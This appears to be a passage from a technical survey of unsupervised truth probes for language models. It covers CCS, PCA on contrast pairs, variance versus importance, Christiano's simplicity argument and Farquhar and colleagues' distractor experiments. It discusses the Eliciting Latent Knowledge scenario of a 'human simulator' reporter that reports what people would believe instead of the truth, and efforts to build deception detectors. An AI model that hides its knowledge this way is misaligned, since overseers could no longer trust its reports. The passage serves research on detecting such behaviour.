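The PCA probe keeps more than 98% of the mean accuracy of CCS, or 95% of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. This could be evidence that truth is salient in language models, but it could also be due mostly to the contrast pairs, since after normalisation they leave little besides the right answer for any method to find.

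Taking differences within pairs already builds in much of what the CCS loss asks for. For a pair with projections $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, the quantity that PCA maximises on average is

$$(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^2 = (z_i^+)^2 + (z_i^-)^2 - 2 z_i^+ z_i^-.$$

The first two terms reward large projections, much like the confidence loss, and the last rewards projections of opposite sign, much like the consistency loss.

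Burns and colleagues compare their PCA probe to a 2016 method for word embeddings (vectors that represent single words). That method finds a gender direction by applying PCA to differences such as "she" minus "he". Its developers chose pairs that differ in gender, so it would be odd to infer that gender is the most prominent property of words in general.

Ordinary activations contain much larger sources of variance other than truth than the differences between contrast pairs do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7, measured over the text of 88 articles. In untrained copies of the model, the leading direction never accounted for much more than 5%. The two texts of a contrast pair probably share most of what such a direction encodes, so subtracting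 one text's activations from the other's would remove most of it.

The choice of pairs can also change what the leading direction means. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He computed the leading direction of their differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using activations at the final full stop so that both came from the same token. This computation doesn't require knowing which sentence is true, because swapping the two reverses the sign of $c_i$ but leaves $c_i c_i^\top$ unchanged, and the leading direction depends only on the sum of these matrices. However, whoever writes the pairs must know the facts. CCS avoids this by pairing both possible answers.

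Vicidomini scored the direction by AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. On 45 pairs about facts the model could demonstrably recall, the direction reached 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a supervised probe. On CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, it reached 0.792, compared with 0.854 for the probe. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of these statements. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, the direction fell to 0.638, while the supervised probe still reached 0.841. A single direction for truth therefore worked best on uniform material that the model could recall well.

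Negation caused a more serious failure. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all the true negated sentences below the false ones. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the direction that reverses under negation and only 0.157 with the one that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence. The most prominent difference between the true and false sentences in each pair was therefore not truth in general. Schouten and Bloem had found a similar direction in statements about cities.

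### What untrained probes show

An untrained probe with a random direction averages about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This makes 50% a misleading baseline for CCS, since a trained probe that reaches 80% may have improved little on its starting point. Collin Burns, CCS's lead author, took the result as a bit of additional evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient.

A simple calculation supports him. Let $f$ be the share of the variation in the differences that comes from truth, and suppose the rest is bell-shaped, unrelated to truth and spread over many directions. For a random direction, the truth part of the projection then varies in proportion to $f$ and the rest in proportion to $1-f$. Averaging over all directions, and counting the better of the two readings for each, gives an accuracy of

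$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}.$$

Random probes average 60% accuracy if truth accounts for 10% of the variation in the activations, and 75% if it accounts for half. The 64% average that Fry and colleagues measured over their datasets corresponds to about 18% of the variation. On these assumptions, the accuracy of random probes roughly measures how salient truth is, and truth is very salient on the easiest datasets.

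Random probes average above 50% only because each is scored on the better of its two readings. Every direction is as likely as its opposite, so without this choice the average would be exactly 50%. The choice adds little when a probe's outputs are unrelated to the truth. Coin tosses on 400 questions, scored the same way, would average about 52%. The choice matters much more when a probe separates the answers well, because the labels then supply the only missing information, which is which side is true.

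Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which side of a probe is the true side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. This requires the model to represent the truth of joint statements too. In practice, researchers tend to use labels. Canavan and colleagues, for example, choose the sign that gives the higher AUC.

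The 75% accuracy of random directions comes from favourable cases. The test covered UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets where a supervised probe reaches at least 90%. Burns doubted that the result would hold for most models and datasets, and recalled that accuracy was nearly random in one setting he had checked. He also noted that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth, so CCS training still helps a lot even where random directions do well. Many different directions can do well on the same data, and one replication found twenty accurate probes at right angles to one another.

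On less favourable data, even choosing the better sign may not help much. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that CCS reaches 67% accuracy on mathematical word problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, where the task is to judge an assistant's responses. Each figure is the best over all layers and both signs, so the 53% may be no better than chance.

### Why training might make a model track truth

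Burns and colleagues expect models to represent truth because it is useful for many tasks. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific reason, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

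To test for such clustering, they used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each mentioned event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were marked as certain not to have happened. Two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the annotations record whether events happened, not whether the text is accurate. For example, the sentence "The talks did not take place" can be true even though its event is marked as certain not to have happened.

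They then calculated how much a model gains by tracking truth. Each of their artificial texts has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first attribute can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first attribute knows whether to expect a correct one. With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on the last token by

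$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A transformer with one layer can do the checking using only the facts it has memorised. In the simplest version, each subject contributes the attribute it predicts minus itself, and each attribute contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. For "France, Paris", these contributions are

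$$(\text{Paris} - \text{France}) + (\text{France} - \text{Paris}) = 0.$$

For "France, Tokyo", they are

$$(\text{Paris} - \text{France}) + (\text{Japan} - \text{Tokyo}),$$

and nothing cancels. (The model uses separate vectors for a word as input and as output, but the cancellation works in the same way.) False statements therefore produce longer activation vectors.

The next step, layer normalisation, divides each vector by its length, which lets a linear probe detect this difference. Suppose the vector at the attribute also contains two fixed parts of length 1, one for the word and one for its position, and the contributions above enter at half weight. Its length is then $\sqrt2$ after a true statement and $\sqrt3$ after a false one. Dividing by the length leaves a position component of 0.71 after a true statement and 0.58 after a false one, so a threshold between these values separates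 true from false. When the first statement is true, the same rescaling also makes the model assign a higher probability to the attribute it has memorised for the second subject.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of such a model on texts of which 99% were true, it learned in two phases. It first memorised the facts, within 1,000 batches. A linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, when the model also began to lower its confidence after false statements. In this model, the separation was visible in the first two principal components. With 99.9% true texts, the second phase came later, and with only true texts it never came. Small transformers with two to nine layers showed the same sequence on sentences from CounterFact.

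Pretrained models match some of these predictions. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Adding the average difference between true and false activations to layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences, which suggests that the model uses the direction of that difference.

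The two phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, which Ravfogel and colleagues examined at saved points throughout training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model had memorised rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUC of a truth probe rose from 0.59 to 0.83. They found no sign that layer normalisation produced the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route among several.

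Even if the hypothesis is right, "truth" in these experiments means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in the training data, so a misconception that most texts repeat would count as true. The model's training loss also favors representing truth, but a small signal is enough if later layers can use it, so truth need not account for much of the variation in the activations.

### Variance and importance to the model

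The salience view depends on important features taking up a large share of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this on networks that computed several features for separate outputs. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned both perfectly, and the last layer before the output served the same function for both.

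*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. Yet the network did use the direction that encoded the hard feature, because shifting activations along it reversed the network's answers for that feature.

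Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features came from the order of learning, since teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arose because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data also received less variance than common ones of the same difficulty.

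These findings fit poorly with the account of Ravfogel and colleagues. In their small models, truth appears well after the individual facts, and features that a network learns late tend to get less variance. Truth also resembles the hard feature, because neither "France" nor "Tokyo" alone shows whether the two belong together, whereas a single word often shows the tone of a sentence. Schouten and Bloem found that tone ranked above the right answer on COPA. But the bias isn't universal. Some image-recognition networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. In small networks, combining Adam with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, sometimes reversed the bias.

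In language models, too, directions with high variance can have little effect on the output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions held 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, and that removing the variation along them barely affected its predictions. He then shifted activations by the same small distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted distribution of the next token changed. Shifts along the eight directions with the most variance changed it by 0.12 nats (a unit of information) on average, shifts along random directions by 0.56, and shifts along the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive by 6.0. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models he tested, variance was spread more widely, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for the output. Even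 so, these models needed at least 70% of their dimensions to predict almost as well as they did with all of them.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) likewise reports that keeping only the eight GPT-2 directions with the most variance, which hold about 95% of the total, ruined the model's predictions. It defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, and describes sensitivity as roughly uniform across dimensions. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be concentrated in the same directions as variance. Quemy's measurements suggest that the output is unusually insensitive to the directions with the most variance, which would better explain the result.

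A supervised probe can also easily read a feature that is not salient. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear probe could distinguish what a model had learned in one training stage from what it had learned in another, although the activations for the two stages overlapped completely along the first two principal components. The first ten components held less than 30% of the variance, so, unlike in GPT-2, a few directions did not dominate the activations. High accuracy from a supervised truth probe is therefore no evidence that PCA would find the same direction.

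Even if truth stands out in the activations, that does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information a model represents from information its later computations rely on. The intervention on Llama-3-8B is some evidence that the model uses its representation of truth. But the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments passed the same kind of test while accounting for about 5% of the variance.

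Unequal variance also affected classifiers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on the networks' activations, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. An unsupervised probe is in a similar situation when truth and a distractor both satisfy its objective.

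## The view that truth is the simplest thing for a probe to report

A probe can read a feature that accounts for little of the variance, so the case for truth probes does not have to depend on truth being prominent. Another argument is that truth is simpler to read out than anything else that fits the training data. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in December 2022, in a comment on an online post in which Burns explained his wider hopes for unsupervised methods.

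### Christiano's argument and Burns's reply

Burns preferred unsupervised methods because they don't depend on what people can check. Christiano thought the choice between labels and no labels mattered less than it seemed, and that the core question was how simply a model represents truth. If a model represents truth linearly, an honest probe needs only one direction. A probe that works out which answers will look true has to compute far more, so the honest probe is much simpler than almost any that cheats. A preference for simple probes would then select the honest probe with or without labels. If decoding truth takes a complicated function, that preference is unreliable in both cases.

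Training on labels leaves a similar tie. If a probe has 4,096 weights, a hundred labelled texts constrain them in at most a hundred directions, and how the probe classifies other texts depends on which of the remaining solutions training reaches. Christiano thought that adding any available labels could only help, but that a method that needs them to perform well has probably overfitted.

His core hypothesis was that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss", which means using everything the model knows to give whatever answer scores best in training. He thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his own credence at 75% to 80%, but most of that came from cases where someone first adjusts the model's prompt or training. Without those adjustments, it was less than 40%.

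Burns's case for optimism starts with a prompt that lists hard questions and their correct answers, which no person knows. A good enough text predictor that can answer the next question should continue with a correct answer, and it helps if the predictor represents the earlier answers as correct. Burns therefore expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment. Christiano agreed that the model would continue correctly and in some sense represent truth. He was less sure that the representation would be simple to decode, especially in systems not trained on human text.

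Christiano also found the CCS results hard to interpret. Activations unsurprisingly contain clean features close to what the model is about to answer, so matching the model's answers is weak evidence. He estimated that CCS closed about half of the gap between those answers and a supervised probe, but on the five-model averages in the previous section it closed only about a quarter. The supervised probe is an uncertain benchmark because it may also learn from its labels what the task is. It is also linear, so it gives little evidence on whether a more flexible probe would find more.

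Burns tried small neural networks as probes, and they did about as well as linear ones but less reliably. He suspected this was because current models have a roughly linear representation of what a human would say is true. He also didn't want to rely on simplicity alone, and hoped to find enough properties of truth to distinguish it from everything else.

### Translating knowledge or imitating a human

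The cheating strategies Christiano had in mind come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state, so a truth probe is a very small reporter.

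People train the reporter on situations that they understand well enough to label. Two reporters do equally well on these:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor has to represent the swap to forecast the video correctly. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. No such case appears in training, because people could not label it correctly. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it would copy them.

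One remedy is to add a penalty for complexity to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \beta\, C(\text{reporter}).$$

Here $C$ measures how complicated the reporter is, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two reporters have the same $L_{\text{answers}}$, so the one with the smaller $C$ has the lower total loss. This would seem to be the direct translator, because it only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, while a human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way to reason from it. Training a separate reporter for a single question should widen the gap, since the translator then needs only a few concepts and the simulator still needs nearly everything.

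Christiano and colleagues reject this remedy because the predictor may be very large. Translation can keep getting more complex as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a human depends on the human and stays the same. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, "How many people are in the room?" may need a very long definition in those terms.

They use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, as an example. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only coarse counts and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the cell pattern of each kind of object, while the human simulator has to store only the rules for how the objects behave. Suppose there are twenty kinds of object, these rules take 1,000 bits, and a pattern takes one bit per cell. If patterns are 5 by 5 cells, the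 translator needs 500 bits and is simpler than the human simulator. If they are 10 by 10 cells, it needs 2,000 bits and is more complex, assuming the rules still take 1,000 bits.

### Attempts to repair the penalty

A translator's many parameters might provide a way to favour it over a human simulator. They describe how the predictor stores human concepts, so they also describe part of the predictor. A translator that fits one predictor gives gibberish with most others, while a human simulator needs only the predicted video and works with a wide range of predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could evade this penalty by making a few spot checks and answering nonsensically if the predictor is not the expected one. The checks are easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe, which even a huge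 predictor can be, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms.

Penalising computation time seemed more promising to them. The predictor has already computed its conclusions about the world, and a translator can reuse them, whereas a human simulator has to start again from the video. This only helps if the training questions require hard enough reasoning. If a person's conclusions are quick to compute, simulating the person again takes less computation than translating once the predictor is large.

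Other proposals came from a contest in early 2022, which drew 197 entries. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes several that penalise a reporter for reading many of the predictor's activations. But a reporter may need fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. Suppose a thief has tampered with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and the thief will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor's information about the tampering is then enough to determine what people will believe, but the reporter needs more information to determine whether the diamond is still there.

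Restricting the reporter to a small, fixed set of activations doesn't solve this either. A predictor might store facts as a list of sentences in an internal language, with no fixed place for any given fact. An honest reporter then couldn't find a fact by reading the same few activations each time.

All these counterexamples are imagined predictors. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that succeeds however the predictor works, so they rejected a penalty if they could find one plausible case where it failed. The counterexamples don't show how often real models resemble these predictors, so they are consistent with Christiano's better than even odds. In his comment, he wrote that the conditions for every approach to fail seemed "kind of crazy".

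A linear probe can report truth only if the model has already done the translating and stores the result along a direction. Otherwise, the probe will fail to find truth however strongly its training favours simplicity.

### Four measures of simplicity

To use the penalty, we have to define $C$. Christiano and colleagues use the squared length of the reporter's weight vector in their pseudocode, but warn that a real system would need more care. At least four measures are common, and they can rank the same reporters differently.

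*Linearity* rules out neural networks as probes but does not distinguish between single directions. The *weight norm* is the length of the weight vector. A probe has greater *sparsity* when fewer of its weights are nonzero. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write the probe in an agreed code.

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates and contain two features. Feature A sits on one coordinate, where texts have a value of 0.5 or −0.5. Feature B is spread evenly over all the coordinates with an irregular pattern of signs, and texts have a projection of 2 or −2 along its direction. We want a probe for each feature that outputs 0.993 or 0.007, which requires a score of 5 or −5. The probe for A needs a weight of 10 on its coordinate. The probe for B needs a weight norm of 2.5, or about 0.04 per coordinate. We measure description length by counting 12 bits to name a coordinate,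 8 bits for the size and sign of a weight, and 1 bit for each further sign.

| Measure | Probe for A | Probe for B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Linear | Linear | Tie |
| Weight norm | 10 | 2.5 | B |
| Non-zero weights | 1 | 4,096 | A |
| Description length | 20 bits | About 4,100 bits | A |

The last line depends on the code, since B takes fewer bits than A if its signs are all positive and the code has a short expression for "the same weight everywhere". Sparsity depends on the coordinates, and rotating them can put B on a single coordinate and spread A over thousands without changing either weight norm. Anyone who claims that truth is the simplest feature therefore needs to specify a measure and give a reason to think that training favours simplicity by that measure. Early stopping and weight decay act on the size of the weights, so the weight norm is the most relevant of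 the four measures for ordinary probes.

### A clean direction with little variance

The weight norm is also the measure most closely tied to salience, since a probe needs larger weights to read a weaker feature. A probe needs a norm of $5/s$ to give scores of 5 and −5 to texts with projections of $s$ and $-s$.

Suppose the two texts of each contrast pair have opposite activations, which vary along 100 orthogonal directions. Truth has its own direction, along which every true text has a projection of exactly 0.1 and every false text has a projection of −0.1. Along each of the other 99 directions, the projections have a standard deviation of 1. A probe along the truth direction classifies every text correctly, so truth could hardly be simpler to read. Yet this direction accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance. PCA would rank it last, and by the formula in the previous section, random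 probes would average 50.3% accuracy.

Now suppose one of the other 99 directions carries a distractor that is just as clean, with projections of 1 and −1. Probes for truth and for the distractor are both linear. If each feature has its own coordinate, they are also equally sparse and have about the same description length. But the distractor probe needs a weight norm of 5, while the truth probe needs 50, so a penalty on the squared norm is a hundred times larger for truth. A preference for small weights would therefore favor the distractor here, even though truth has a perfectly clean direction.

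The hard feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues was somewhat like truth in this example. It was difficult to compute from the input but easy to read out afterwards, despite its low variance. Christiano's argument only needs truth to be easy to read out. A preference for reading one direction over doing elaborate computation does not depend on variance, but it also gives no reason to pick between two directions that are both easy to read out.

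### Other features that take only one direction

Christiano compared an honest linear probe with reporters that have to calculate what will look true to a person. This comparison favours honesty, since a single weighted sum cannot carry out a person's reasoning. But the model may already have done that reasoning, and then a linear probe can read the result.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* considers the possibility that a reporter could reuse the good model of people that a predictor needs to forecast human behaviour. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a side issue, because a large reporter could build its own model of people. A linear probe can imitate a human only by reusing the predictor's model, and a probe that does so is no more complex than an honest one if the predictor stores the human's belief along a direction. Their discussion of interpretability mentions the simplest version,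 in which one neuron represents whether there is a diamond and another might represent whether a human thinks there is one.

Like a word match, truth in a contrast pair is a match between two things, in this case the answer in the text and the right answer. Let $y = 1$ for a text that ends in "Yes" and $y = -1$ for one that ends in "No", and let $s = 1$ if the right answer is "Yes" and $s = -1$ if it is "No". The text is correct when $sy = 1$. Now let $t$ be any other property of the question with values 1 and −1, such as whether it contains a certain word. The product $ty$ also changes sign between the two texts of a pair, so it satisfies the consistency requirement just as well as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of arbitrary labelling in their proof.

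A linear probe can read such a product if the model has computed $ty$ and stored it along its own direction, separate from those for $t$ and $y$. If the activations contain only $t$ and $y$, each along its own direction, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if all four are equally common.

Language models appear to do this often. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments on LLaMA-2-13B with statements about which country a city is in. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this combination has no obvious use. It could still do so after the activations for statements with and without "not" were each centred on their own average, as normalisation does for "Yes" and "No" texts.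 In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still detect each word, but on the combination they did no better than the 75% a probe can reach when the model doesn't represent it. The model's representation of the combination therefore seems to result from what it learned in training.

Such a match is as simple as truth when simplicity is measured by the number of directions. But the combination was less salient than the words it came from, since the words showed up in the first three principal components and the combination only from about the sixth. One explanation in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* was that models devote more resources to features that help them predict text, while many combinations are by-products. Truth could be one of the useful features even though it is formally a match. A probe with small weights would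 then tend to track truth rather than an accidental match.

The same explanation gives truth no advantage over another agent's beliefs. As also noted in the discussion, Alice's beliefs are useful for predicting what she will say, which is a reason to expect a model to represent them prominently too.

Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to exclude most of the unwanted probes that simplicity does not. These checks should work well against probes that only match words. Suppose a probe outputs "true" when exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. It labels "Oslo is not in Peru" true and "Lima is in Peru" false. If the two sentences are joined by "and", the result contains "not" but no "Alice", so the probe labels it true despite having labeled one half false. A probe for Alice's beliefs passes this test whenever her beliefs are coherent. For their two neurons, Christiano and colleagues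 suggest looking at how each is connected to others. This requires knowing how the model computes a feature as well as how easily a probe can read it. Burns hoped instead to list all the truth-like features and find further properties that identify the model's own belief.

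## The view that unsupervised probes find whatever is most prominent

Arguments about simplicity cannot settle which feature a probe will learn from real activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to ordinary prompts, and unsupervised probes often no longer found the right answers. They concluded that these probes find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be truth.

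Farquhar, Varma and colleagues start from the theorems about tied probes, which leave only inductive biases to explain why CCS succeeds when it does. In a companion post, they object that these biases depend on too many unprincipled choices, so researchers can easily convince themselves they have found a model's knowledge when they have found something else. They think anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge, rather than one of many other things, has the burden of proof.

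They were initially enthusiastic about CCS and spent a long time trying to turn it into a deception detector, which would compare what a probe finds in the activations with the model's statements.

### Models, data and probes

Farquhar and colleagues used three datasets from the original CCS work: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ yes-no questions, and DBpedia, where the task is to identify a short text's topic. They mainly used activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model from March 2022. They also used T5-11B, an older model with 11 billion parameters, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. All three models date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

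Most of the experiments compare a default prompt with a modified one. For each prompt, the researchers trained CCS and PCA probes and ran k-means, which sorts the contrast-pair differences into two clusters. They ran every method from 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, not only those with the lowest loss. The CCS probes had no weight decay, so only the limit of 1,000 steps kept their weights small. At the learning rate used for Chinchilla, a weight can move by at most about 1 in that many steps.

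A supervised probe served as an upper limit, but its accuracy was measured on the questions it was trained on, so a high score is weak evidence that the activations contain the right answers.

### Two random words

In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word after the answer word, so a pair might end in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana".

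All the unsupervised methods did well on Chinchilla with the default prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy on the reviews dropped to about 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by the extra word with high accuracy. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy and others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. In a plot of the first three principal components, the extra word separated the pairs most clearly, and the review's sentiment was visible but less prominent.

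Varma said in an interview with Filan (2024) that some probes from these runs had learned neither the sentiment nor the extra word, and that the team could not work out what they had learned. He also thought the probes that had learned the extra word tended to have lower loss. If so, keeping the lowest-loss probe from ten runs, as Burns and colleagues did, would have made the results worse.

The effect varied with the data and the model. On BoolQ, Chinchilla's results were similar, though its accuracy was not high even with the default prompts. On DBpedia, the first principal component tracked the right answer and the second tracked the extra word, so PCA and k-means did well. CCS found sometimes one feature and sometimes the other. T5-11B showed the same pattern as Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracy, and all its unsupervised probes were near chance on DBpedia. The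 extra word had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, but some of its CCS probes still learned it.

Varma suspected that the words were so prominent partly because Chinchilla was trained only to predict text. A word that makes no sense in its context can disrupt such a model, and he expected less disruption in models trained to follow instructions. The results for T5-FLAN-XXL fit this explanation.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on six other models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, CCS reached 53% accuracy on the reviews and PCA 51%, compared with 94% for a supervised probe. The other models gave comparable results, so the effect is not specific to Chinchilla.

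### How a shared word can satisfy the loss

This result looks impossible at first, because the two texts of a pair contain the same extra word. A probe that detects the word gives the same output for both texts, but the CCS loss is lowest when the outputs are opposite. For example, a probe that outputs 1 for every "Banana" text and 0 for every "Shed" text has a consistency loss of 1 on every pair. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection in the comments on the companion post.

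Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, answered that the probes had learned whether the extra word matches the answer word, which is the product $ty$ from the previous section. Here $y$ is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and $t$ is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The exclusive-or of "positive" and "Banana" is true when exactly one of them is present. The product is −1 in exactly those cases, so it carries the same information.

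| End of text | Answer word $y$ | Extra word $t$ | Product $ty$ | Output of a probe for $t$ | Output of a probe for $ty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe for $ty$ gives opposite outputs within each pair, so its loss is zero. Its averaged verdict is 1 for both "Banana" texts and 0 for both "Shed" texts. It seems to detect the extra word if you look only at the verdicts.

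Normalisation does not remove this feature. Among the "positive" texts, $y$ is always 1, so subtracting the group's average sets it to zero, and likewise for the "negative" texts. But $ty$ is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, so its average is already zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The right answer is also such a product, so normalisation leaves it in place for the same reason. Shah therefore saw no obvious way to remove the distractor by further normalisation without removing truth as well.

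Varma preferred to describe the effect as entanglement, because the model need not compute an exclusive-or on purpose. It is enough that the answer word affects the activations slightly differently after one extra word than after the other. Suppose that switching from "negative" to "positive" changes the activations by $(10, 1, \pm 0.5)$ in "Banana" texts and by $(10, -1, \pm 0.5)$ in "Shed" texts, where the sign of the last number depends on whether the review really is positive. Normalisation subtracts the average difference, $(10, 0, 0)$, which leaves

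$$(0,\ 1,\ \pm 0.5) \quad\text{or}\quad (0,\ -1,\ \pm 0.5).$$

The second coordinate depends only on the extra word and has four times the variance of the third, so the PCA probe learns the extra word. In this example, the interaction between the words is only a tenth the size of the answer word's own effect, but the probe picks it up because normalisation removes the answer word's effect and leaves the interaction.

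Laurito and colleagues derived the same leak and tested a remedy based on it. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels $y$ and $ty$ but leaves $t$. They then clustered the pairs by these averages and normalised each cluster separately. Within a cluster of "Banana" pairs, $ty$ equals $y$, so normalisation removes both. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%, and the leading component then separated the reviews by sentiment. The improvement supports the entanglement explanation and suggests that truth was the next most prominent feature after the extra word.

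The remedy could also remove the information about truth that the probe is meant to find. If the averages separated positive reviews from negative ones, the clusters would match the correct answers, and normalising within them would erase the difference. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no such information, and they found that this held in practice.

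### Whether models represent such combinations generally

Marks accepted that a probe for the product would have a low loss, but doubted that language models represent such products along their own directions. None of the published plots showed such a direction. Shah replied that the team had seen them in other plots, but he did not remember whether those plots came from the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. He suggested that models might have these directions because representing $y$, $t$ and $ty$ along three separate directions lets later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two words with a single weighted sum. He thought the pattern would recur in other contexts but called this speculation.

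Marks's main argument against it was that linear probes would then transfer badly to new data. Suppose someone trains a supervised probe to detect the answer word, using only "Banana" texts. In these texts $y$ and $ty$ are identical, so the probe relies on both. If $A$ and $B$ are the sizes of the two features, and the probe weights each in proportion to its size, its score is

$$A^2 y + B^2 ty.$$

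On "Banana" texts this is $(A^2 + B^2)\,y$, and the probe classifies every text correctly. On "Shed" texts it is $(A^2 - B^2)\,y$, which is zero if the features are equally large, so the probe's accuracy is at chance. Real probes often transfer much better than chance.

Shah replied that basic features such as $y$ are usually more salient than their combinations. If $A = 2$ and $B = 1$, the score is $5y$ for "Banana" texts and $3y$ for "Shed" texts, so the probe still classifies every "Shed" text correctly, but with less confidence. He predicted that the problem would appear once normalisation had removed $y$. The score would then be $B^2 ty$, and a probe trained on "Banana" texts would get nearly every "Shed" text wrong.

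Marks ran the "Alice:" and "Bob:" experiments described in the previous section to prove Shah wrong, but concluded that Shah was right. He got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". As Shah expected, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements. Probes transferred much less well from affirmative to negated statements.

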